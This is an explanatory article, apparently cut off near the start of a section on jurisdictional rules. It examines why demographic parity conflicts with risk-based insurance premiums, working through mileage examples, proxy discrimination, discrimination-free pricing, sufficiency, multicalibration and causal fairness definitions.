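# Demographic parity and risk-based pricing in insurance

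## How risk-based premiums conflict with independence

Insurers have to set the price of a policy before they know what it will cost them. Most use risk-based pricing, which means they estimate how much a customer will claim on average and charge in line with the estimate. Somebody who drives 20,000 miles a year therefore pays more than somebody who drives 3,000. A characteristic used in the calculation, such as annual mileage, is called a rating factor.

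Independence, also known as demographic parity, is a fairness criterion from machine learning. It requires prices to be statistically unrelated to a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex whose use in pricing is restricted by law or social norms. The whole distribution of prices must be the same for each group. If 30% of men pay less than $400, then 30% of women must too, and the same goes for every other amount.

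Risk-based premiums conflict with independence when groups differ in expected claims, or in the factors that predict them. Suppose men drive more than women. An insurer that prices on mileage will then charge men more on average, even if it never asks anyone's sex. To remove the difference, it has to charge some people more than it expects them to cost so that others can pay less, which is a cross-subsidy. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a long-running dispute between actuarial fairness, where a premium equals or closely tracks expected loss, and solidarity fairness, where people share the burden of losses more equally. It cites research suggesting that the public accepts some cross-subsidy as long as prices broadly follow risk.

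### What a premium contains

The expected loss is the average claims cost an insurer predicts for a policyholder, before expenses and profit. If one in twenty drivers of a certain kind has an accident each year, and the average accident costs $6,000, the expected loss for each driver is $300. Most of these drivers will cost the insurer nothing that year and a few will cost it thousands, but it can't tell beforehand which ones will have accidents.

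The premium also includes loadings. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) lists these as the expense of settling claims, commissions to agents and brokers, other costs of winning business, administration, taxes and fees, and a provision for profit and contingencies. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Estimating Future Costs for Prospective Property/Casualty Risk Transfer and Risk Retention* (2017), the standard that American actuaries follow when they estimate such costs, also includes reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. According to the Board's *Expense Provisions for Prospective Property/Casualty Risk Transfer and Risk Retention*, expenses make up a significant part of the rate in most lines of business, and in some lines they can exceed the provision for losses.

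The way an insurer spreads its loadings changes the premium gap between groups. If two groups have average expected losses of $360 and $480, a loading of $100 a policy leaves the gap at $120, while a loading of 30% widens it to $156. Some papers, including *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026), compare premiums before loadings. The figures below also exclude loadings.

A person's expected loss is an estimate that depends on what the insurer knows. When an individual's own record is too thin to be credible, the Casualty Actuarial Society allows the actuary to use the experience of similar risks, and the class average then serves as the estimate for each member. Low-mileage drivers, for example, include careful people and reckless ones, who all pay the same until the insurer finds a factor that separates them. Every tariff therefore pools some unequal risks, and the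 dispute is over which differences in risk insurers may ignore.

### The actuarial rule and the legal test

The society's statement contains four principles. The first is that a rate is "an estimate of the expected value of future costs". The second is that a rate provides for all the costs of the risk transfer. The third is that it provides for the costs of an individual risk transfer, which the society presents as equity among policyholders. The fourth is that a rate is reasonable and not "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory" if it is a sound estimate in this sense.

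The society's board rescinded the statement in December 2020 and confirmed the decision the following April. In May 2021, the board reversed itself under pressure from actuaries who represented regulators and consumer interests (Insurance Journal, 2021). The statement is now available "for reference for U.S.-regulated ratemaking". A rule that ties rates to cost makes riskier people pay more, but it also restrains insurers that would like to charge loyal customers extra because they are unlikely to shop around. This is one plausible reason the consumer side fought for it.

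*Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), the Actuarial Standards Board's ASOP No. 12, governs American actuaries' choice of rating factors. Under this standard, rates are equitable if differences in rates reflect material differences in expected cost, and "fair" is often used in place of "equitable". The board acknowledges in its covering memo that it defined both words in a very limited context that applies only to rates. The standard is therefore not evidence that risk-based prices are fair in some wider sense, because it makes them fair by definition.

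Under the standard, an actuary should choose factors related to expected outcomes but doesn't have to show that they cause those outcomes. This hardly matters for mileage, since more time on the road means more chances to crash. But it matters a good deal for a factor such as postcode or occupation, which may predict claims partly because it also predicts the customer's demographic group.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, an exposure draft that the board approved in September 2023, would revise the 2005 standard. It would call for a rational explanation of why a factor relates to risk, but still would not require proof of causation. It would also direct actuaries to consider the potential for "unintended bias" and to understand how the law defines and treats protected classes. It would not require equal prices across groups. According to the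 board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), a task force was still developing the revision during 2025, and the board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* page lists it among the drafts awaiting adoption. The 2005 text therefore remains the current standard.

American state law uses the same three-part formula as the actuaries. Arizona's *20-383. Rate standards*, for instance, forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. It defines a rate as excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high underwriting profit for the class of business, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the services rendered. Under New Hampshire's *Chapter 412 Regulation of Forms and Rates for Property and Casualty Insurance*, a rate is inadequate if, among other grounds, it is so low that its continued use endangers the insurer's solvency.

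"Unfairly discriminatory" is the part that bears on independence, and its legal meaning is narrower than the everyday one. Under California's *Insurance Code section 11732.5*, as published by Public.Law, rates discriminate unfairly if, allowing for practical limitations, price differences "fail to reflect equitably the difference in expected losses and expenses". The Rhode Island statute that Counsel Stack reproduces has almost the same wording. By this definition, a higher average price for one racial group isn't unfair discrimination if the group's expected losses are higher to match, but a price that ignores a real difference in cost might be. Laws that ban particular factors, such as sex or race, apply in addition to this general test and can override it.

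A worked example from the Society of Actuaries (2016) shows how the three parts of the test can give different results. An insurer charges better-than-average, average and worse-than-average risks 0.50, 1.00 and 2.00. Its cost data indicate that every rate should rise by 50%, to 0.75, 1.50 and 3.00. It proposes 0.60, 1.20 and 3.00 instead, so the first two groups get less than the full increase. None of these rates is likely to yield an unreasonable profit, and the discounts are unlikely to threaten solvency. Nobody would pay more than the data indicate, but the differentials would no longer match the costs, because the worst risks would pay five times as much as the best while costing four times as much.

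### Two groups of drivers

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers from group A and 1,000 from group B. A driver's expected loss is $300 a year at low mileage and $600 at high mileage, whatever the group. Low-mileage drivers make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

Risk-based premiums depend on mileage, so they average $360 in A (0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $600) and $480 in B (0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $600). Nobody pays a different price because of group membership, but price and group are still statistically dependent, since 80% of A pays $300 and only 40% of B does.

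As long as the insurer prices on mileage alone, 80% of A and 40% of B will pay the low-mileage price, whatever it is. Changing the prices therefore makes the two distributions match only if the low-mileage and high-mileage prices are equal. To cover its claims, the insurer would then have to charge everyone $420.

| Drivers | Number | Expected loss | Flat price | Overpayment per driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
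| A, low mileage | 800 | $300 | $420 | $120 | $96,000 |
| A, high mileage | 200 | $600 | $420 | −$180 | −$36,000 |
| B, low mileage | 400 | $300 | $420 | $120 | $48,000 |
| B, high mileage | 600 | $600 | $420 | −$180 | −$108,000 |

Group A as a whole pays $60,000 more than it costs to insure, or $60 a head, and group B pays $60,000 less. This cross-subsidy between the groups is smaller than the $144,000 cross-subsidy from light drivers to heavy drivers, which also runs within each group. The 400 light drivers in B each pay $120 too much, under a rule meant to equalise prices for their group, while the 200 heavy drivers in A each save $180. Anyone who defends the flat price as help for group B has to accept that it helps only the group's heavy drivers and overcharges its light drivers.

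The flat price is also hard to reconcile with the statutory definition. Heavy drivers cost twice as much to insure as light ones but pay the same, so the price does not reflect the difference in cost. An insurer would need a practical limitation or some other law to justify the flat price.

The flat price brings in $840,000, exactly what the claims cost, so it threatens solvency only if customers respond to it. They may respond through adverse selection, in which low-risk people buy less cover when it is priced above their risk, raising the average cost of those who remain. The 2005 standard's appendix gives the example of nineteenth-century assessment societies, which failed after selling life insurance at rates that did not depend on age. The strength of the effect depends on the market, particularly on whether people are free to go without cover.

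### Discrimination in the narrower senses

Risk-based pricing fails independence in this example, although the insurer does nothing that most actuaries would call discrimination. Direct discrimination means using the protected attribute itself to set a person's price, and the insurer never uses group. Proxy discrimination occurs when a permitted factor reproduces the effect of a protected attribute because the two are correlated.

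Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) show in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* how a protected attribute can affect premiums even when the insurer leaves it out. An insurer that omits the protected attribute D charges the unaware price E[Y | X], which is the expected claim Y given only the permitted factors X. This price is an average of E[Y | X, D] over the groups, weighted by each group's share among people with the same X. When X helps predict D, the weights vary with X, so information about D enters the price.

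In a variant of the example, drivers in B cost $120 more than drivers in A at every mileage. One in three light drivers belongs to B, as do three in four heavy drivers. The unaware prices become $340 for light drivers and $690 for heavy drivers. The difference between them grows from $300 to $350, although driving more adds only $300 to anyone's expected loss. The extra $50 arises because heavy drivers more often belong to B, and heavy drivers in A pay it too. A discrimination-free price removes this effect. The insurer estimates expected loss using the protected attribute, then averages over the attribute with weights that don't depend on the person's other factors.

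In the original example, group adds no information once the insurer knows mileage, so the most accurate price, the unaware price and the discrimination-free price are the same, $300 or $600 depending on mileage. Banning either kind of discrimination would therefore not change the gap between $360 and $480.

Much the same is true of a recent attempt at a compromise by Zhang and colleagues, who put pricing on a scale. At one end, which they call pure solidarity, people with the same permitted factors pay the same premium whatever their protected attribute. With mileage as the permitted factor, the premiums are again $300 and $600. They also require the premiums in each risk class to cover that class's expected loss, which rules out the transfer from light to heavy drivers that the flat price depends on. Solidarity in this sense allows a large difference between groups.

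### Equal averages and equal distributions

Some papers use the name demographic parity for a condition weaker than independence. Boonen and colleagues define it as equal average premiums in the two groups, and add that this implies the premium is statistically independent of the attribute. In fact, independence implies equal averages, but groups with the same average premium can still have very different premium distributions. Lindholm and colleagues use full independence, under which the probability of paying at most any given amount is the same in every group.

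Equal average premiums do not guarantee independence. If the tariff has only two prices, set by mileage alone, equal averages require a flat price, which also satisfies independence. But an insurer that can also use group could add $60 to every risk-based premium in A and subtract $60 from every one in B. Drivers in A would then pay $360 or $660, and drivers in B would pay $240 or $540. Both groups would average $420, but no driver in A would pay the same as any driver in B, and at equal mileage the A driver would pay $120 more.

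Boonen and colleagues measure demographic parity by the ratio of the two groups' average premiums. For the risk-based tariff the ratio is 0.75, which correctly indicates a gap. For the tariff that moves $60 from one group to the other, the ratio is exactly 1, a perfect score, even though that tariff plainly sets prices by group.

Conditional demographic parity is a milder requirement, under which prices must have the same distribution across groups only among people who share the rating factors accepted as legitimate. If mileage is accepted, the risk-based tariff passes, because all light drivers pay $300 and all heavy drivers pay $600. If no factor is accepted, the condition is the same as ordinary independence. Whether a tariff passes therefore depends largely on which factors are accepted, and statistics can't determine that. Somebody has to decide whether driving a lot is a choice people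 should pay for or, say, a consequence of where they can afford to live.

### The conflict in general

The conflict in the mileage example does not depend on its particular numbers or on its crude, one-factor tariff. The proof uses group calibration, the condition that average premiums equal average losses in each protected group. P denotes the premium before loadings and Y denotes the loss.

Independence gives E[P | A] = E[P | B].

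Group calibration means that the average premium P equals the average claim cost Y within each group, so E[P | A] = E[Y | A] and E[P | B] = E[Y | B]. Independence implies that the average premium is the same in both groups, so E[P | A] = E[P | B]. Both conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have the same average claim cost, E[Y | A] = E[Y | B].

Independence and group calibration can therefore both hold only if average losses are equal across groups. This result does not depend on how the insurer sets its prices, so better data or a more flexible model won't remove the conflict. The weaker version of demographic parity leads to the same conflict, because the argument requires only that average premiums be equal across groups.

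An insurer that uses group membership can improve on a flat price, but it can't avoid the subsidy. Suppose it ranks the drivers in each group by mileage, breaking ties at random, and charges the lowest 40% of each group $300, the next 40% $450 and the top 20% $600. Prices are then independent of group and still rise with mileage. But the average is $420 in both groups, so A again pays $60 per driver more than it costs to insure. The scheme also discriminates directly, because every light driver in B pays $300, while half the light drivers in A, chosen at random, pay $450 and the rest pay $300.

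The smaller the higher-cost group, the less each member of the other group pays to subsidize it. If the insurer breaks even and both groups pay the same average price, each member of the lower-cost group overpays, on average, by the difference in average losses multiplied by the higher-cost group's share of customers. With groups of equal size, that is $60, half of the $120 difference. If B made up a tenth of the customers, each driver in A would overpay by $12 and each driver in B would save $108.

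Professional standards don't explicitly require group calibration. The Actuarial Standards Board asks that methods for estimating costs have no known significant bias "in the aggregate", and an estimate of $420 for every driver meets that test for the whole portfolio even though it is off by $60 in each group. But the rule that rates follow the cost of the individual risk pushes insurers toward calibration. If an insurer knew each driver's expected loss exactly and charged it, the average premium in every group would equal that group's average expected loss. The 2005 risk classification standard even suggests that when prices don't depend on gender, an actuary might still separate the classes by gender to test whether the system is viable in the long run.

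### When there is no conflict

The conflict disappears when expected losses have the same distribution in every group. If 60% of drivers in both A and B had low mileage, the $300 and $600 tariff would be independent of group and would match average losses in each group.

Risk-based premiums can violate independence even when two groups have the same average loss. Suppose everyone in A drives a moderate distance and costs the insurer $450, while half of B costs $300 and half costs $600. Both groups average $450, so the proof does not rule out a price that is both independent and calibrated, and a flat $450 premium is one. The risk-based tariff still fails independence, because it charges everyone in A $450 and everyone in B either $300 or $600.

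A tariff can also satisfy independence while containing a subsidy that the prices alone don't reveal. If groups A and B have the same mix of mileage but B costs more to insure at each mileage, prices based only on mileage will have the same distribution in both groups, but they will be too high for A's costs and too low for B's.

An insurer can deliberately achieve independence by pricing only on factors that are unrelated to the protected attribute. This makes premiums less accurate, since the insurer may have to discard much of what it knows about risk. Lindholm and colleagues consider this approach but think it too restrictive where the discarded factors are legitimate predictors of claims.

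Lindholm and colleagues also object that independence depends on who a company's customers are. In their example, two insurers use the same rating factor, which predicts claims equally well for both. The factor is slightly correlated (0.1) with the protected attribute among the first insurer's customers and uncorrelated among the second's, so only the second insurer may use it. They conclude that the first could charge only a flat price equal to the average claim, and that such a rule would distort the market.

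The worry about distortion seems right, but the conclusion about the flat price holds only for a tariff that uses the first factor alone. The paper's example contains a second permitted factor, which has no effect on average claims but correlates strongly (0.9) with the protected attribute. A price that rises with nine times the first factor minus the second is independent of the attribute, because the two correlations cancel, and its correlation with expected claims is still 0.99. The insurer could therefore keep nearly all its accuracy, but it would be charging people for a characteristic that doesn't affect their expected claims.

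## A price without proxy discrimination that still fails independence

Lindholm and colleagues designed the two-insurer example with the 0.1 and 0.9 correlations to test whether a price that hardly anyone would call discriminatory meets the usual fairness criteria from machine learning. The price failed all three criteria they tried (independence, separation and sufficiency). They described this as puzzling and invited readers to comment.

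### The Gaussian example

Each policyholder has two permitted factors, X1 and X2, and a protected attribute D, which here is a score rather than one of two groups. All three are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 and X2 are independent, while D has a correlation of 0.1 with X1 and 0.9 with X2. Claims Y are also normal, with mean X1 and variance 1 + X2². The model is unrealistic because claims can be negative, but it makes the calculations easy.

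X1 therefore determines a person's average claims cost, and X2 determines only how widely claims vary around that average. Once the insurer knows both, D provides no further information about the person's claims.

An insurer with full information would charge E[Y | X1, X2, D] = X1, and an insurer without D would charge E[Y | X1, X2] = X1. X2 would be an excellent proxy for D, but D doesn't help predict average claims once X1 is known, so an accurate model doesn't need a proxy for it. The discrimination-free price is also X1. This price is uncontroversial because people with the same X1 have the same average claims and pay the same amount, whatever their D.

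The price fails independence because X1 is correlated with D. The average price is 0.2 among people with D = 2 and 0 among people with D = 0, and even a small difference like this violates independence.

Separation, also known as equalized odds, requires the price to be independent of D among people with the same claims. Among people who claimed the same amount, some had a high X1 and a lucky year, while others had a low X1 and an unlucky one. Their prices therefore differ, and those who pay more tend to have a higher D. For any claim amount, the covariance between price and D is a tenth of the remaining variance in X1. It would be zero only if X1 could be determined exactly from claims, and there would be little need to insure such a predictable risk.

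Sufficiency, also known as predictive parity, requires claims to be independent of D among people who pay the same price. The price X1 doesn't meet this condition because the spread of claims depends on D. Among people who pay 0, the variance of claims is about 1.2 for those with D = 0 and about 4.5 for those with D = 2, because an extreme D usually comes with an extreme X2. An insurer that charges only the expected loss ignores this spread, so the failure seems less worrying than the other two. X1 does satisfy a weaker form of sufficiency that compares only average claims, because people who pay X1 have average claims of X1 at every value of D.

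The same price satisfies independence at the second insurer, where X1 and D are uncorrelated. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024) add in *What is fair?* that each insurer would have to treat the permitted factors in its own way to satisfy independence. They think this would be hard to explain to customers and perhaps impossible to regulate.

This objection is weaker against a market-wide rule. If a regulator measured independence across all policyholders, X1 would be acceptable for both insurers or for neither. The 2024 paper notes that adjustments calculated from a market-wide population should produce independence across the market, though not within each portfolio.

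### The unaware and discrimination-free prices

The prices that coincide in the Gaussian example come apart when D affects expected losses. The best-estimate price uses all the information, including the protected attribute:

μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d].

The unaware price is a weighted average of these best estimates:

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(D = d | X = x), summed over the groups d.

A model fitted to X alone reproduces the weights P(D = d | X = x) automatically, even if the insurer has never recorded D. The discrimination-free price uses fixed weights P* instead:

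μ*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(D = d).

A common choice for P* is each group's share of the portfolio. The two prices can differ only if X helps predict D and expected losses depend on D among people with the same X. The Gaussian example meets only the first condition.

The mileage example meets both if every driver in B costs $60 more than a driver in A with the same mileage (half the $120 in the earlier variant). Light drivers then cost $300 in A and $360 in B, and heavy drivers cost $600 and $660. B supplies 400 of the 1,200 light drivers and 600 of the 800 heavy ones, so the unaware prices are:

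- light: 2/3 × $300 + 1/3 × $360 = $320
- heavy: 1/4 × $600 + 3/4 × $660 = $645

Each group makes up half the portfolio, so the discrimination-free prices are:

- light: 1/2 × $300 + 1/2 × $360 = $330
- heavy: 1/2 × $600 + 1/2 × $660 = $630

| Price | Light, A | Heavy, A | Light, B | Heavy, B | Average, A | Average, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $300 | $600 | $360 | $660 | $360 | $540 | $180 |
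| Unaware | $320 | $645 | $320 | $645 | $385 | $515 | $130 |
| Discrimination-free | $330 | $630 | $330 | $630 | $390 | $510 | $120 |
| Flat (independence) | $450 | $450 | $450 | $450 | $450 | $450 | $0 |

All four tariffs raise $900,000, which is what the claims cost. Of the $180 gap under the best-estimate tariff, $60 arises because B's drivers cost more at every mileage and $120 because more of them drive a lot. Leaving out group removes the $60 but adds back $10, because the unaware tariff overcharges for heavy driving by $25 and B has more heavy drivers. The discrimination-free tariff removes that $10 and leaves the $120, which comes from pricing on mileage.

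Removing the proxy effect makes the tariff less accurate. Light drivers cost $320 on average but pay $330, while heavy drivers cost $645 but pay $630. The tariff also moves further from group calibration, since A's drivers now overpay by $30 on average instead of $25.

Lindholm and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy in a simulated health portfolio. The women average 35 years old and the men 45. Expected costs rise with age, women between 20 and 40 cost 20 units more, and men of all ages cost 10 less. The mean squared error is 100 for the best-estimate price, 197 for the unaware price and 218 for the discrimination-free price. In this example, most of the loss comes from leaving out gender, and the rest comes from preventing age from acting as a proxy for it.

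The discrimination-free price also brings in too little money in that simulation, averaging 39.63 against average claims of 41.25. It gives women and men equal weight at every age, but most customers in the expensive 20 to 40 age range are women. The mileage tariff breaks even because the extra cost of B is the same for light and heavy drivers. If only B's heavy drivers cost the extra $60, the discrimination-free prices would be $300 and $630, and the insurer would fall $12,000 short.

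### Neither requirement implies the other

The 2024 paper gives a formal test for proxy discrimination. The test compares two portfolios that differ only in the statistical relationship between the permitted factors and the protected attribute. Each type of customer costs the same in both portfolios, and the group shares and the distribution of the permitted factors are also the same. A pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it produces the same prices in both.

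The unaware method fails this test. If 60% of each group drove lightly, instead of 80% of A and 40% of B, the unaware prices would change from $320 and $645 to $330 and $630, while the discrimination-free prices would stay the same.

Using this definition, Lindholm and colleagues prove that avoiding proxy discrimination doesn't guarantee independence, separation or sufficiency. Their counterexample is similar to the Gaussian one but simpler. Women are younger than men on average, expected claims equal age, and men's claims vary more. The price equals the customer's age, so it involves no proxy discrimination, but it fails all three criteria.

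They also prove that a price can satisfy independence while containing proxy discrimination. In their example, the expected claim is 2X1 − 3D, and X2 has no effect on claims. The expected value of D given X1 and X2 is (X1 + X2)/3, so the unaware price is 2X1 − (X1 + X2), or X1 − X2. X2 therefore enters the price only because it helps predict D. X1 and X2 have equal covariances with D, which cancel in the price and leave it independent of D. The discrimination-free price is 2X1, which is not independent of D.

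The same thing can happen with drivers. Suppose heavy driving adds only $50 to the expected loss, and drivers in B cost $120 less than drivers in A at each mileage. Light drivers then cost $300 in A and $180 in B, and heavy drivers cost $350 and $230. With the same numbers of drivers as before, the unaware price is $260 for both light and heavy drivers. Everyone pays the same, so independence holds. But the price is flat only because heavy mileage is evidence that a driver belongs to B, the cheaper group, and this exactly offsets the $50 cost of the extra driving.

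The discrimination-free prices are $240 and $290. Drivers in A would pay $250 on average and drivers in B $270, although B is cheaper to insure. Removing proxy discrimination therefore creates a gap in average prices where there was none. The authors acknowledge that proxy discrimination can mask differences between groups as well as widen them. In their health simulation, the discrimination-free price has the largest gap between women and men when age and gender are strongly correlated.

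In a further example, the price satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency but discriminates directly. A permitted factor X is the sum of the protected attribute D and an unrelated component that predicts claims. The most accurate price is based on that component, which is found by subtracting D from X. The price is therefore independent of D, but two people with the same X pay different amounts if their D differs. A regulator that checked only the three statistical criteria would approve a tariff that openly uses the protected attribute.

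A price can avoid proxy discrimination and satisfy independence at once, but it may be useless. When mileage is the only factor, for example, the price has to be the same for everyone.

### Measuring the two separately

Since the two problems are distinct, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, measure each with its own number. The measure of demographic unfairness, UF, is the share of the variance in prices that lies between the groups' average prices:

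UF = Var(E[price | D]) / Var(price).

The measure of proxy discrimination, PD, is the mean squared distance between the insurer's prices and the nearest prices free of proxy discrimination, divided by the variance of the insurer's prices. Under this measure, a price is free of proxy discrimination if it has the form c + Σ v(d) × μ(x, d), where c is a constant and the weights v(d) are the same for everyone, are not negative and add up to at most 1. Such prices include discrimination-free prices, flat prices and blends of the two. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

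The paper applies them to a motor portfolio from around 2000, with 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims. The insurer had recorded each customer's ethnicity, in five categories, to monitor whom it was insuring, but didn't use it to set prices. One category had a claim frequency of 36%, while the others ranged from 23% to 26%.

| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
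| Unaware | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

Removing all proxy discrimination from the unaware price lowered UF by only about a sixth. Most of the remaining difference between ethnic groups in this portfolio therefore came from factors that predicted claims in their own right. The authors warn that the ordering in the table may not hold in other portfolios, because a discrimination-free price can increase demographic unfairness.

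Lindholm and colleagues judge the PD of 0.00277 to be substantial, despite how small it looks, after comparing it with deliberate distortions of the model. The figure is an average over very different customers, and proxy discrimination was most severe for drivers around the age of 20 in the ethnic category with the high claim frequency. One rating factor, which the authors left unnamed for commercial reasons, contributed more than any other. Its most common level covered 61% of the high-frequency category and between 82% and 86% of each of the other categories.

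UF can miss changes in price gaps because it stays the same when an insurer widens or narrows all the differences between its prices in proportion. In the mileage example with the extra $60, UF is 0.17 for both the unaware and the discrimination-free tariffs, although the gap falls from $130 to $120. A tariff halfway between the discrimination-free price and the flat price, at $390 and $540, would cut the gap to $60 but leave UF at 0.17. The gap in dollars is therefore worth reporting as well. The authors note that UF can also be zero when the groups have equal average prices but different price distributions.

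PD has a different limitation, which follows from the decision to accept flat prices. The $260 tariff for light and heavy drivers has a PD of zero because PD depends only on the prices. The same tariff involves proxy discrimination under the 2024 test, which depends on how the insurer arrived at the prices. PD was designed for prices from a model that an auditor can't inspect, and this is a reasonable compromise, but an auditor who relies on PD will miss proxy effects that happen to flatten the tariff.

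### Protected data and the choice of weights

To calculate a discrimination-free price, an insurer has to know how expected losses vary with the protected attribute, so it has to collect data it isn't allowed to base prices on. An insurer that has never recorded ethnicity can calculate an unaware price, but it can't tell how much of that price comes from inferring ethnicity.

An insurer may need to know the group of only some customers. Lindholm and colleagues describe a method that fits a model on the permitted factors alone but gives each customer a weight of P(D = d) / P(D = d | X = x), so that people whose group is unusual for their factors count for more. In the mileage example, B makes up half of all drivers but only a third of light drivers, so each light driver in B gets a weight of 1.5 and each light driver in A gets 0.75. The weighted average cost of light drivers is then $330,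 which is the discrimination-free price. The method depends on a reliable estimate of how group varies with the permitted factors. Lindholm and colleagues warn that it may introduce a different kind of bias if the customers who disclosed their group aren't representative.

The insurer must also choose P*, and the definition hardly restricts the choice. In the mileage example, putting all the weight on A gives discrimination-free prices of $300 and $600, and putting it all on B gives $360 and $660. The gap between the groups is $120 either way, because changing the weights shifts both prices by the same amount. The weights can also change the gap when group affects expected costs more for some customers than for others. If only B's heavy drivers cost the extra $60, the gap would range from $120 with all the weight on A to $144 with all the weight on B.

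Using each insurer's own portfolio shares partly recreates the problem that Lindholm and colleagues find in independence. If B made up a tenth of another insurer's customers, its discrimination-free prices would be $306 and $606 instead of $330 and $630, for the same drivers with the same expected losses. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing common weights. But with half the weight on each group, the insurer with 10% B customers would collect $24 more per driver than its claims cost, and an insurer with 90% B customers would collect $24 less. Both would then need to adjust their price levels, so their prices would differ again.

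### Sufficiency and multicalibration

In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) argue that sufficiency is the right criterion for private insurance. They use the weaker form, which requires that people who pay the same premium have the same average claims in every group. Suppose women and men both pay $800, but the men's expected claims are twice as high. The men then get twice as much expected cover for their money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same price.

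They reject separation because insurance exists to spread the cost of bad luck, so the claims that people turn out to have shouldn't determine what they pay. They reject independence because they assume that private insurance involves no deliberate subsidy from low risks to high risks. When groups differ in average risk, equal average premiums require such a subsidy, which the assumption rules out. Someone who thinks that motor insurance, for example, should include some subsidy has no reason to accept this assumption.

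The original mileage tariff of $300 and $600 satisfies sufficiency in this form, because drivers with the same mileage cost the same in both groups. The flat price of $420 fails it, because B's drivers cost more on average than A's. No price can satisfy both sufficiency and independence when the groups' average losses differ. Under independence, the same share of each group pays each price. If people who pay the same price also cost the same on average in both groups, the groups' overall average losses must be equal. This result is stronger than the conflict between independence and group calibration, because sufficiency allows premiums to be above or below cost.

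When group affects expected losses, the discrimination-free price also fails sufficiency. With the extra $60 in B, light drivers in both groups pay $330, but they cost the insurer $300 in A and $360 in B. By the baker comparison, A's drivers get a bad deal. Yet the insurer can't correct this without charging the groups different prices at the same mileage, which is direct discrimination.

Sufficiency has a practical advantage: an insurer can test it by comparing the claims of people who pay similar premiums. The test can show a difference between groups, but it can't prove that there is none, especially when the groups are small. A tariff can also pass while overcharging some members of a group and undercharging others, if the errors average out.

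Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, develop a stricter version. A premium is multicalibrated if the people in each group who pay any given amount also cost that amount on average:

E[Y | price = p, S = s] = p, for every price p and group s.

Multicalibration implies group calibration, so it too conflicts with independence when groups have different average losses. The best-estimate price satisfies multicalibration if the sensitive attribute S is one of the rating factors. The insurer can correct any other tariff by replacing each price, within each group, with the average claims of the group members who pay it. This correction turns the unaware prices of $320 and $645 back into the best-estimate tariff, with its gap of $180.

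If the starting tariff is flat, with everyone paying $450, the correction charges all drivers in A their group's average cost of $360 and all drivers in B their group's average of $540. The corrected tariff is multicalibrated, although it ignores mileage and discriminates by group alone. Multicalibration ensures that prices match costs on average within each group, but it does not require the insurer to distinguish between individuals in the same group.

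Denuit and colleagues recognise that their criterion is unsuitable for attributes that insurers are not allowed to use. If using S is prohibited, a multicalibrated price exists only in the exceptional case where average claims among people who pay the same premium do not depend on S. They therefore propose the criterion for sensitive attributes that insurers can lawfully use in pricing, such as disability or health status in some settings.

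They tested the method on 677,991 French motor policies. Multicalibration reduced the prediction error, measured by Poisson deviance, from 36,311 to 33,780, which they contrast with the loss of accuracy that fairness requirements usually bring. But recalibrating the premiums without regard to group had already reduced the error to 33,883, so nearly all the improvement came from correcting a poorly calibrated starting model. The experiment shows that the procedure works on a large portfolio, but the groups were three bands of vehicle age, so it isn't evidence about prices for people of different sexes or races.

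### Causal definitions

Under a causal definition, it matters why the permitted factors are correlated with the protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person's price would have been the same if they had belonged to another group and everything caused by group membership had changed accordingly. Suppose drivers in B cover more miles because housing discrimination has pushed them further from their jobs. In another group they would have driven less, so a price based on mileage fails. If B's mileage is high only because this insurer happens to advertise to couriers who belong to B, changing a driver's group would not change their mileage, so the price passes, even though the data and the prices could be identical in the two cases.

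The goal of other causal approaches is to charge for the effect that the permitted factors themselves have on claims. Lindholm and colleagues note that the discrimination-free price equals this effect under additional causal assumptions. If driving more raises anyone's expected loss by $300, the discrimination-free tariff charges $300 for it. This tariff permits the $120 gap between the groups, including any part that results from past discrimination.

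The paper's own definition avoids causal assumptions because a model can infer group membership from other factors whether or not the link is causal. Many of these links come from the mix of customers an insurer happens to have. Insurers also can't observe everything that affects claims, such as a driver's current state of mind, so they often can't verify the assumptions that a causal estimate needs.

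Lindholm and colleagues admit that their approach has a limitation. An insurer that tracks how and when people drive may learn so much that knowing their race adds nothing to its predictions. The unaware and discrimination-free prices are then the same, and there is no proxy discrimination to remove. But a factor such as night-time driving may itself result from historical limits on where people could live and work. For this reason, although the researchers think independence is unreasonable as a general requirement, they recommend that insurers monitor price differences between groups and investigate the causes.

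## What insurers may not price on, by jurisdiction

Most insurance laws govern which facts about a customer insurers may use, and the effect on the price gap between groups is a by-product. Hardly any mention independence. The rules fall into four kinds: bans on using a protected attribute, bans on using proxies for it, limits on unequal outcomes, and exceptions that let insurers use an attribute when actuarial data support it. Most jurisdictions combine several of these, often with a different rule for each attribute and line of insurance.

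### Four kinds of rule

A ban on using an attribute such as race stops direct discrimination, and the insurer charges the unaware price. Boonen and colleagues note that this amounts to conditional demographic parity with every other factor accepted as legitimate, the least demanding version of that condition. In the mileage example where B's drivers cost $60 more at each mileage, a ban on using group cuts the gap in average prices from $180 to $130. A ban makes prices independent of the attribute only if the remaining factors are statistically unrelated to it.

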